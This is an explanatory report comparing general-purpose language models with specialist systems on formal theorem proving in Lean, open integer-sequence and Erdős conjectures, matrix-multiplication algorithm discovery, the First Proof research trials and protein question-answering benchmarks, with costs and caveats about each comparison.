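Of the 14 geometry problems, LEAP solved two, Aristotle and each version of Numina-Lean-Agent solved one, and the others solved none. Olympiad geometry is hard to express in Lean without a library made for the purpose. AlphaGeometry 2 had already solved 84% of the 2000–2024 IMO geometry problems. Those are different problems, but the gap is so wide that a purpose-built geometry system is still clearly the better tool. Its advantage comes from avoiding Lean, so it isn't evidence that specialised Lean provers beat general models. Those provers also did poorly on geometry.

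### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is a yearly mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. The 2025 exam had 12 problems worth a total of 120 points. The best student scored 110 and the median student scored 2.

On their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved none of the 12 problems at pass@128, according to Kung and colleagues. Hilbert solved four and Aristotle nine. LEAP, Numina-Lean-Agent and Axiom Math's closed system, AxiomProver, solved all 12. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to use Lean tools, solved 11, as Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. The best general and specialist systems are thus practically level on these problems.

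LEAP was the fastest of the three systems with perfect scores, with reported times totalling 822 minutes, against 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent. These totals are a poor measure of efficiency, since the systems used different models and Numina-Lean-Agent did everything in sequence.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, describe in more detail how they reached their perfect score. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and the basic Lean tools solved four problems. The team then added an "informal prover", a version of Huang and Yang's cycle of checking and revision that runs on Gemini 3 Pro for up to 20 rounds. With this tool the agent solved 11 problems. On one of them, ten independent attempts at a proof failed, but five rounds of revision produced a proof that the agent could turn into Lean.

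The team changed its method for the last problem, A5, which asks for a proof that among all permutations with a certain property, the alternating ones are the most numerous. The agent repeatedly got stuck on the central lemma, and the team suspected that its working context had become too long. They had a separate agent work on that lemma alone, with a hint from GPT-5.2, and raised the budget from the usual $50 or so to about $1,000. Adjusting the method to a test problem is a reasonable way to get a proof, but it makes the score weaker evidence than one from a fixed method.

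In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues at Meta (2026) later achieved the same result with a fixed method. They put GPT-5.2 in a simple loop with Lean and solved all 12 problems in one run each. The whole set cost $565, including $82 for A5. They chose GPT-5.2 because it predates the problems or their solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model LEAP used, came out in February 2026, after the contest, so published solutions may have been in its training data.

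On the newer problems of the 2026 Olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released five months earlier, used the same loop to prove all six in Lean at an average cost of $54 each. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for about $8 each. AxiomProver also proved all six, as did EasyProver, a scaffold that uses an ordinary Claude Fable 5 with no additional training and is described in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). Apart from geometry, competition problems in Lean are now too easy to show which kind of system is better.

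### Why feedback helps general models

A bare general model does so badly at formal proof mainly because it struggles with Lean, not the mathematics. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct informal proof of each olympiad problem and asked it only to translate the proof into Lean. Its pass@128 scores did not change, and its average success rate on the Advanced set rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. A long Lean proof has many places for a small error, and a model that has to write it in one attempt cannot find out where the errors are.

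A separate experiment on the 30 Basic problems compared independent attempts with revision. In one condition, each model made 128 independent attempts at each problem. In the other, it made one attempt and could revise it up to 20 times after reading the compiler's messages.

| Model | 128 separate attempts | One attempt, up to 20 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 36.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 10.0% | 6.6% |

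Gemini did better with about a sixth as many tries, while Goedel-Prover-V2 did slightly worse. Kung and colleagues think that revision depends on abilities a general model already has, such as interpreting an error message, following instructions and keeping track of a long exchange. A model that has mostly learned to turn statements into proofs may lack these abilities.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is small. Goedel-Prover-V2 fell only from three problems to two, though Gemini's gain of five is more convincing. Kung and colleagues describe specialised models like Goedel-Prover-V2 as small, so the difference may come from size as much as from breadth of training. Specialised models can also learn to work with feedback, although they need separate training for it and general models don't. Seed-Prover 1.5, which was trained to use tools, solved almost the whole Putnam paper.

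Feedback also has to reach the model in a usable form. Moalla and colleagues compared their loop, h1, with another simple scaffold, AxProverBase, both using Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of $20 per problem. AxProverBase makes the model rewrite the entire proof after each round of feedback, and it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems. h1 solved 69. It lets the model edit a file in small steps, compiles every edit in Lean, and allows the model to look up theorems at any time. Of AxProverBase's failed compilations, 42% stopped at an invalid library import, a mistake that h1's file makes impossible. A general model's poor score at formal proof can therefore be due to its scaffold.

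### Open conjectures about integer sequences

Adamczewski's *OEIS Open* (2026) contains 492 conjectures that had no known answers, taken from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences. One OEIS conjecture, which h1 has since proved, is that a certain sequence obeys the rule a(n) = 4a(n − 1) − a(n − 3) + a(n − 4) from n = 4 onwards. A system succeeds if it proves either a conjecture or its negation in Lean.

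Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had attempted these conjectures first. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) introduced the system. In its full version, many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write and modify proof sketches, which can contain unproved parts. A smaller Gemini model ranks the sketches, and the search favours the highest-ranked ones for further work. The copies can send individual parts to AlphaProof, the specialist system that helped win silver at the 2024 Olympiad.

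Adamczewski, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, replaced all this with one general model, a command line, a text editor and a tool that tells the model how much of its budget is left. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, the results were:

| System | Resolved, of 492 | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
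| AlphaProof Nexus, as its developers reported | 9% | roughly $10 |

On a random subset of 100 conjectures, the general models did no better with 476,000 mathematics papers to search, or with a more elaborate scaffold that let them delegate work and keep notes. Spending more improved their results by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. With a $200 limit on that subset, Claude Fable 5 reached 44%.

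The costs in the table leave out failures. Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures and failed on 345, and Adamczewski says attempts typically ended at the spending limit. If every failure used its full $50, the run cost about $18,700, or roughly $127 for each conjecture resolved. The $10 figure is accurate for successes but far too low for planning a budget. It is also unclear how much AlphaProof Nexus spent on its failures, so the two systems may not have had equal resources.

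The general models were also newer. GPT-5.5 came out about two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside AlphaProof Nexus, and Opus 4.8 came out about three months after it. Progress in general models over those months presumably explains part of the threefold gap. Even so, the developers of a complex system with a specialist component soon had to compete with a plain model that anyone could use.

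Errors in the Lean statements are a smaller concern. A Gemini-based agent translated the conjectures into Lean, and some translations are probably wrong, which tends to make the statements easier to prove. Human reviewers examined all 44 of AlphaProof Nexus's results and found no such errors, but Adamczewski did not review the translations. Still, every system had the same 492 statements, so a few easy ones should not favour one system much. Adamczewski also rechecked Opus 4.8's proofs with a second program, which lowered the model's total only from 147 to 144.

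These conjectures are open but mostly obscure. The AlphaProof Nexus team asked Gemini to choose ones that were interesting, suitable for automatic proof and not famous. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for nearly half, the database lists no links or references about the sequence. High scores on this set show that general models can settle many neglected questions cheaply, but they don't show that the models could settle questions mathematicians have worked hard on.

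### AlphaProof Nexus with and without AlphaProof

Moalla and colleagues compare systems that use the same general model, so release dates don't confound the comparison. AlphaProof Nexus also has a basic version, which runs a single agent in a loop with Lean, without the population of sketches, the rankings or AlphaProof. Its developers had already found that the basic version could solve more problems than the full one for the same money, if it had enough attempts.

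The h1 loop is similar to the basic version. The model edits a Lean file until it submits a proof or reaches a limit on the number of turns. An outside program checks the submission. If the check fails, a language model summarises what has been proved and what went wrong, and the work continues from the current file with that summary. The loop includes no instructions on how to divide up the problem. The paper's title alludes to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with more computing power eventually beat those built on human expertise.

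h1 and the basic and full versions of AlphaProof Nexus all used Gemini 3.1 Pro on six open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On the five problems that all three systems solved at least once, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. Three attempts by the basic AlphaProof Nexus succeeded 75.4% of the time at $191, and the full version 76% at $317. When Moalla and colleagues include h1's spending on failed searches, its average rises to $138.

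This is the best available test of whether a specialised prover adds anything to a general model, and on these five problems it did not add enough to justify the cost. But five problems is a very small sample, and the full version differs from the basic one in several ways besides AlphaProof, so some other component may account for the wasted money.

On the sixth problem, Erdős 125, however, full AlphaProof Nexus found a solution and did better than the basic version, while all sixteen of h1's attempts ended when Lean ran out of time. A specialist prover may have made the difference there, but it was not necessary, because LEAP later solved all nine of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without any specialised prover. LEAP's task was easier in one respect, since Kung and colleagues gave it only problems they knew a machine could solve, whereas AlphaProof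 Nexus had to find the solvable ones in a larger collection.

Cheaper general models also beat some trained provers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, solved 43 of 100 advanced algebra problems in h1, with a limit of about $14 per problem. Leanstral 1.5, Mistral's open model for Lean, has a published score of 34. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the original AlphaProof's score of 50 with a limit of only about $0.30 per problem, and solved 64 with a limit of about $5.

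### Results that favour specialised provers

Kung and colleagues themselves write that general models often do worse than specialised provers, and cite two benchmarks from earlier in 2026. In one, *FormalProofBench*, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave 13 general models 200 graduate-level problems in Lean, with up to 40 turns to search the library, run code and submit a proof. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5%. These scores are low, but Ravi and colleagues tested no specialised prover, so the results are not evidence that a specialised prover would have done better.

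Most of the reported failures came from trouble using Lean. In an algebraic geometry exercise, Opus 4.5 found the right strategy but omitted some of the information Lean needed to apply a definition, while GPT-5.2 included it and succeeded. Weaker models often searched repeatedly for theorems that did not exist. Models that ran more code tended to score higher, though the relationship was modest. These models all date from around 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved 90 of the 100 advanced algebra problems in h1.

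*TaoBench* (2026), the other benchmark, tests whether provers depend on the definitions in Lean's Mathlib library. In one problem, the natural numbers, addition and "less than or equal to" are defined from scratch, and the prover must then prove the principle of backwards induction: if a property holds for n, and always passes from a number to the one before it, then it holds for every number up to n. A matching version uses Mathlib's own definitions. Kung and colleagues report that general models often trail specialised provers on these benchmarks, which counts against the simple view that broader training makes a model more adaptable.

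Aristotle, a specialist, won more clearly on *Formal-AVS* (2026), a set of 60 theorems about statistical methods that remain valid when researchers check their data repeatedly during a trial. Aristotle proved 53. The best general model, with one attempt at each theorem, proved 22, and general models proved none of the theorems that connect several functions. A scaffold with four rounds of revision solved the first of those but did not close the gap. Four rounds is very little compared with LEAP or h1, which can work for hours. The result therefore shows that Aristotle is a much better choice for someone who wants an answer without building a good scaffold, but not that it would beat a general model in a good scaffold.

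Aristotle has also failed on longer work. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), it failed to formalise either of two research papers on Erdős problems after tens of hours. A scaffold for long formalisation projects turned the two papers into about 27,000 lines of checked Lean, covering all seven target theorems.

Axiom Math's system, AxiomProver, ranked first in September 2026 on a public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems hosted by Lean, with 264 problems solved. Outside participants submit their own solutions, so the ranking partly reflects who chose to take part and how much they spent. The organisers also usually removed problems that Aristotle could solve with a single query, and Lean's description of the leaderboard acknowledges that this handicaps Aristotle. At least AxiomProver's scaffold is specialised, but the system is closed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its success comes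 from specially trained models and how much from general ones.

### Small provers

Specialised provers can be very small. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one with 4 billion parameters that solved 86.1% of MiniF2F, a standard set of olympiad-level problems, with up to 32 attempts per problem (pass@32). DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an older specialist with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4%. The smaller model needs little compute to run, so it could be useful for the many routine steps in a large formal project.

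A small specialised prover is much less useful for hard problems. The larger Pythagoras-Prover, with 32 billion parameters, solved 93 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from past Putnam papers. In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598, at an average cost of $1.08 per problem. Part of this difference comes from the scaffold, because Pythagoras-Prover wrote its proofs without feedback. Still, DeepSeek V4 Flash is cheap enough that the small prover's low running cost is seldom a reason to prefer it for hard problems.

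Several systems have solved all or nearly all of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. Logical Intelligence reports that its *Aleph prover* solved every problem at an average of about $74 each. With GPT-5.5, h1 also solved them all, for an estimated $18 each including failed attempts, and EasyProver solved 669. Many solutions to these old contest problems are public, and nobody outside the companies knows how many were in the general models' training data.

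Ganguly and colleagues therefore made a harder test from computer programs. They translated solutions to programming exercises into Lean and had a language model write claims about what each program does. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 such claims within 30 minutes each. The proofs are difficult because they must account for details such as integer overflow and loops that change a list in place. The test has no results for specialised provers yet.

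### Self-testing and hybrid systems

Most of these comparisons come from people who were testing their own system. Kung and colleagues designed LEAP, created Lean-IMO-Bench and ran most of the rival systems on it themselves. Lean can verify LEAP's proofs, but not whether the rivals had suitable settings or enough time. Results also vary when a system is tested again. Aristotle solved nine Putnam problems in Kung and colleagues' test and ten in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved four of 23 graduate-level theorems when the company Math Inc. ran it, and seven when Moalla and colleagues did, under the same four-hour limit. Differences of two or three problems are therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another. The gap in *OEIS Open* is much larger, and Adamczewski was not promoting a prover of his own.

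Systems also increasingly combine the two kinds of model. Hilbert, Aristotle, Seed-Prover 1.5 and the full AlphaProof Nexus all use general models to reason informally and specialised ones to write Lean. According to Aarhus University, where one of the developers of AlphaProof Nexus works, the strongest systems for research mathematics are typically scaffolds around leading general models, whether they write formal or informal proofs. Almost all systems with published designs now include a general model, and developers can sometimes remove the specialised prover without much loss.

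Kung and colleagues still see a use for specialised provers. They suggest that a general model could plan the proof while a small specialist fills in the individual steps, but leave that design to future work. Hilbert's weak results don't rule it out, because Hilbert's search was worse than LEAP's even before the specialist was involved. A fair trial would give LEAP or h1 a specialised prover as an optional tool and measure how many more problems it solves for the same money.

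## Which kind of system leads in algorithm discovery and research mathematics?

Most of the competition problems and formal benchmarks had known answers, and the open conjectures among them were mostly obscure. In algorithm discovery and research mathematics, success means finding something that specialists have looked for and not found. The two kinds of system can be compared directly on one such problem, multiplying small matrices. Google DeepMind worked on it first with a specialist system, AlphaTensor (2022), and then with AlphaEvolve (2025), the search procedure built on general Gemini models.

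### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices computes each of the 16 entries of the answer as a sum of four products, so it needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. One of his products, (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), contributes to two entries of the answer. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so it takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications to use Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside each product of blocks.

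The savings compound for larger matrices. A method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with R multiplications can multiply 1,024×1,024 matrices with R⁵, because 1,024 is 4⁵. That is about 1,074 million multiplications if R is 64, 282 million if R is 49 and 255 million if R is 48. This works only if the method never assumes that ab equals ba, which is generally false when a and b are blocks of a matrix. An older method multiplies 4×4 matrices with only 46 multiplications, but it makes this assumption, so its savings do not compound.

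AlphaTensor turned the search into a single-player game. Each multiplication in a method like Strassen's multiplies a combination of entries from the first matrix by a combination of entries from the second, then adds the product to some entries of the answer. Three lists of coefficients describe it completely. The game starts from a 16×16×16 table that records which products belong in which entry of the answer. On each move, the player chooses three lists, and the program subtracts their combined effect from the table. When only zeros remain, the moves form a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move. Each move lowers the score by a point, so finishing in fewer moves scores higher.

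In arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, there are about 280 trillion possible moves on each turn. AlphaTensor's network, which was not trained on text, learned to choose among them with a version of the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. It also practised on tables that its developers had built from random moves, which gave each table a known solution.

AlphaEvolve used Gemini to improve a search program, which then found the algorithm. Its developers started with an ordinary program that takes random coefficients and adjusts them until they form a valid algorithm. Gemini proposed edits to this program, such as new ways to add noise or to push coefficients towards whole numbers and halves. An automatic scorer recorded the smallest number of multiplications that each edited program reached.

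| Matrices and arithmetic | Record before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | no result |
| 4×4 by 4×4, ordinary numbers | 49 | 49 | 48, with complex coefficients |
| 4×4 by 4×5, ordinary numbers | 64 | 63 | 61 |
| 2×4 by 4×5, ordinary numbers | 33 | 33 | 32 |
| 5×5 by 5×5, ordinary numbers | 98 | 98 | 93 |

AlphaTensor's 47 and AlphaEvolve's 48 are not directly comparable because the algorithms work in different kinds of arithmetic. AlphaTensor's is valid only modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and some unwanted terms therefore cancel. AlphaEvolve's needs the number one half, which does not exist modulo 2. The fair comparison for 4×4 matrices is in ordinary arithmetic, where AlphaTensor needed 49 multiplications and AlphaEvolve 48. AlphaEvolve still had more freedom, because AlphaTensor considered only whole-number coefficients from −2 to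 2. The third and fourth rows are better evidence, since AlphaEvolve needed fewer multiplications there without using complex numbers. For the 4×4 by 4×5 case, other researchers had already reached 62 by 2025, so AlphaEvolve improved the record by one.

Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon transformed AlphaEvolve's algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices into one that also uses 48 multiplications but no complex numbers. It works in any arithmetic that allows division by two.

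Small search programs with no neural network have also kept up. Days after AlphaTensor found a 96-multiplication algorithm for 5×5 matrices modulo 2, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published one with 95. The flip-graph method starts from a known algorithm and looks for two multiplications that share a factor. It rewrites the pair without changing the algorithm's result, and repeats this until two multiplications merge into one. A flip-graph search also found a 93-multiplication algorithm for 5×5 matrices, a count that AlphaEvolve matched but did not beat.

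A plain general model with ordinary tools can also come close to published records. *The Endless Exam* (2026) tests models by asking for mathematical objects such as large codes or well-spread sets of points. On this test, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra matched 29 of the best published constructions and beat none. Matching a known record is easier than setting one, because the literature often describes how to build the best object.

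Liu (2026), a Stanford mathematician who also builds AI agents for proofs, notes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that systems like AlphaEvolve work best when a program can score the results numerically. Most research problems require an argument, which no simple program can score.

### First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems from their own unpublished research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first formally graded round, held in June 2026. Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online.

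In April the contributors had tried their problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. Those models solved none of the ten problems in the final set. The organisers wanted problems that no standard method would solve, so the scores understate how well general models would do on ordinary research questions.

Each entry had to be code that called publicly available models. The organisers ran every entry, giving it up to 24 hours to attempt all ten problems without human help. Thirty expert referees then graded the anonymised proofs as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two grades counted as passes. A revision was minor if the referee would trust a specialist to make it without a second check.

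| Entry | Main model | Passed, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing entry. The top three entries share a main model, so the differences between them come mostly from their scaffolds. UCLA's scaffold passed the same five problems as the plain model, at 41 times the cost. Nature ranked UCLA ahead of OpenAI, but the two passed the same number of problems.

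ProofCouncil passed two problems that the plain model failed, but it cost 27 times as much. It also failed a third problem because of repeated errors on OpenAI's servers. Both other entries that used GPT-5.5 Pro produced flawless proofs of that problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too. Momus also had technical trouble, so its low score is weak evidence about Gemini's ability.

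ProofCouncil's best proof showed that a system described by an equation with random noise has at most one long-run statistical state. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to prove the same result. ProofCouncil used a different argument and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

Other answers were much worse. On a metric geometry problem written by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem. On a problem about Möbius bands, three entries succeeded by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, but two of them reused his paper's labels without citing it. Referees often found that the AI proofs covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly.

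### How ProofCouncil works

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold in which GPT-5.5 Pro plays both main roles, an author and a critic. The author writes a proof and keeps notes on failed ideas. The critic looks for errors and gaps, and the author then revises the proof.

The author can put a question to a "council" of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of GPT-5.5 Pro, which answer separately. It can also ask a coding agent to run calculations in mathematical software. The critic remembers earlier rounds, but the program replaces it with a fresh copy every three rounds. The loop outputs a proof as a solution only if the author considers it finished and a fresh critic accepts it.

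The fresh critic mattered most on the tenth problem, where the critic with a memory accepted a flawed proof in seven rounds and a fresh one rejected it every time. But critics also made mistakes. One accepted a proof of the eighth problem that the referees rejected, and critics rejected every version of a proof of the third problem that the referees accepted.

Schmitt and colleagues also collected 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, and received reviews of 21 answers. Five were complete solutions, and two more looked promising but needed further checking. Eight made useful partial progress and four made none. The other two solved an easier problem than the one intended. The critic is unlikely to catch this kind of error because it reads the question the same way as the author. The average attempt cost about $213.

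*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with a similar design, an open-source scaffold around general coding agents. The scaffold solved five of 18 research projects from seven experts. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and checker, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed with all 17.

These scaffolds are specialised for mathematics, but the models inside them are general. Howlett (2026) describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as "tuned for math" in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, but it is a product for many kinds of work. No entrant in June used a model trained only on mathematics, so First Proof measured how well general models do on research problems but did not compare them with a maths-only model.

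### Aletheia and the other rounds

Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematical research, did not take part in the June trial, which admitted only publicly available models. Gulf News' *Elite maths trial shows AI still falls short of top human problem-solvers* lists it among the notable absentees. Aletheia is a hybrid system that uses Gemini Deep Think, a general model, to write, check and revise proofs in a repeated cycle.

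Liu reports that Aletheia also produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention and, in a study of 700 Erdős problems, solved four open ones by itself. Liu also reports that in First Proof's informal first round, in February 2026, a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's ten solutions. Experts judged about five of the ten solutions from an internal OpenAI model to be correct.

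The February scores are a poor basis for ranking the two systems. The organisers did not grade that round or control how people ran their systems. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people had picked the best of several attempts to submit.

First Proof's third round, released in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), ProofCouncil received passing grades on nine problems, GPT-6 Astra on seven, MerLean on four, Siege on three and Humanize on none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes Siege as a set of instructions for Claude Opus 5.5 and Humanize as an open-weight system, whose model anyone can download. Proofs received scores from −1 to 1, and Siege received zeros for the five problems it declined to answer.

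In both rounds, a scaffold made for mathematics came first and a plain general model came close behind. This order is more informative than the rise from six to nine, which is not a clean measure of progress because the organisers had changed both the problems and the scoring.

Scaffolds may matter less as models improve. Liu reports that Danus, a scaffold he helped build for GPT-5.5, holds back stronger models, and that its successor dropped several parts. He still expects a scaffold to help whenever a task is too long for the model's working context.

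### OpenAI's unit-distance proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing gives many such pairs. In a grid with spacing 1, each point far from the edges has only four neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those longer distances into 1.

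Erdős's version of this idea gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 1.5 for a trillion points, but it eventually outgrows any gain from a grid.

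The model replaced the whole-number grid with richer number systems from algebraic number theory, in which many more differences have length one. Specialists knew these systems well but had not expected them to help with this question. One might hope that broad knowledge would help a model connect distant fields in this way, but a model trained on all of mathematics and nothing else could also have made this connection.

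OpenAI says that it used a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor given a scaffold to search for proof strategies. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, but nine mathematicians checked the proof itself and wrote a companion paper. Liu adds that Anthropic soon reported a slightly weaker disproof from its Claude Mythos, which would mean that more than one model had the ability.

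### Later claims and their verification

OpenAI's announcements about mathematics need outside checking. In October 2025 one of its executives claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten new results (SiliconANGLE, 2026) from Astra, a general-purpose model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. All ten had Lean proofs, but none had been peer reviewed. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems and had criticised the 2025 claim, called them "big news". Liu notes that researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work.

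In September OpenAI released a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop an infinite value in finite time if a suitable outside force acts on it. A large group of AI agents produced the proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean.

Mint reported that OpenAI's model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Liu says the result does not solve the unforced Millennium problem. The official problem statement allows certain smooth forces in a proof of this kind, which may explain why the two accounts differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen raised a more basic objection, questioning whether the Lean statement matches the claim in ordinary language. The Lean kernel cannot check this. In November, Liu still described the result as disputed.

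OpenAI followed in October with 722 manuscripts, covering 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release, according to Liu. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a proof checker he helped to develop, found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. Eleven is a small sample, and a mistake does not always invalidate a proof, but the number of correct results is still unknown.

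The kind of model that produced the autumn results is less clear. Liu attributes the manuscripts to "an internal model", and Mint credits the same model with the Navier–Stokes proof. Either description could fit a general model or one specially trained in mathematics, so these results are weaker evidence for general models than the unit-distance proof, even if they are all correct.

Anthropic's Claude has contributed to equally ambitious results under a mathematician's direction. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture holds that a polynomial map must be reversible if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how it stretches volume, is a non-zero constant. The counterexample meets this condition but sends different points to the same place. Other researchers verified it within a day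 in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean.

Two larger claims followed on 20 November. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude and which reportedly runs to 17 million lines of Lean. He and Tristan Buckmaster also posted a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can blow up without an outside force. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had independently checked the fluid proof, and its numerical part was unpublished. Neither claim can yet count as evidence that any kind of system leads.

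Public successes are also weak evidence of how often a model fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five general models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a nominal limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the result did not count because it cost $405.

### The missing specialist

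General-purpose models lead in research mathematics. The best evidence is First Proof's two graded rounds, which independent referees judged, and the unit-distance proof, which outside mathematicians checked. Their lead partly reflects a lack of competition, because no model trained only on mathematics has entered a comparable test. AlphaProof Nexus came closest to a specialist success by solving Erdős problems, but LEAP solved the same ones without a specialised prover.

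General-purpose models have a narrower lead in algorithm discovery. AlphaEvolve beat AlphaTensor on several sizes of matrix multiplication in ordinary arithmetic, but it came three years later and had no result modulo 2. For 5×5 matrices, the general models in AlphaEvolve only matched a small program written for that one kind of search.

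## How do general models compare with specialist systems on proteins?

Protein science has several strong specialist systems that rival the best general-purpose models, while research mathematics has none. The protein systems learned from biological data that is mostly missing from ordinary text.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually of 20 kinds, which biologists write as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. AI systems can answer questions about proteins, design new ones from a written brief, predict a protein's structure from its sequence, and predict the effects of mutations. General models are better than science-tuned language models at answering questions. Both are unreliable at design, and purpose-built programs do better on the design tasks they can attempt. Specialist systems are still better at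 predicting structure and, on the available evidence, at predicting the effects of mutations. General models can also operate the specialist systems, which makes the two harder to compare.

### Questions about a protein

*LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a protein's sequence and a question with four possible answers. The 1,797 questions cover 12 tasks, such as identifying the reaction that an enzyme speeds up or where in the cell a protein works. The correct answers come from experimentally confirmed entries in UniProt, a public protein database. To keep out memorised answers, the benchmark uses only proteins released after 1 January 2025.

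The comparison is between general models and three language models that had extra training on proteins or biomedical data: BioMedGPT-R1, EvoLlama and Evolla. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | All 12 tasks | Reaction | Active site | Enzyme code | Heat adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.7 | 79.5 | 84.9 | 24.0 | 17.1 |
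| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.0 | 55.0 | 46.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.2 | 35.0 | 71.2 | 31.0 | 17.1 |
| BioMedGPT-R1 | 31.8 | 35.0 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 19.5 |
| EvoLlama | 24.3 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 22.0 |
| Evolla | 23.0 | 24.0 | 30.8 | 17.0 | 26.8 |

EvoLlama and Evolla did no better than guessing. The general model Qwen3-8B scored 39.2% with the same 8 billion parameters as EvoLlama, so model size alone doesn't explain the specialists' poor results.

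A sample answer in *LiveProteinBench* shows how a language model can handle a sequence absent from its training data. The question was which reaction a short enzyme catalyses. The model used a run of letters typical of one enzyme family, HGGH, and ruled out the other options because those enzymes are much longer or need features that this sequence lacks. Although the protein was new to the database, it belonged to a known family, and scientific papers describe such families at length. A model trained on a wide range of biology texts can therefore do well without special training on sequences.

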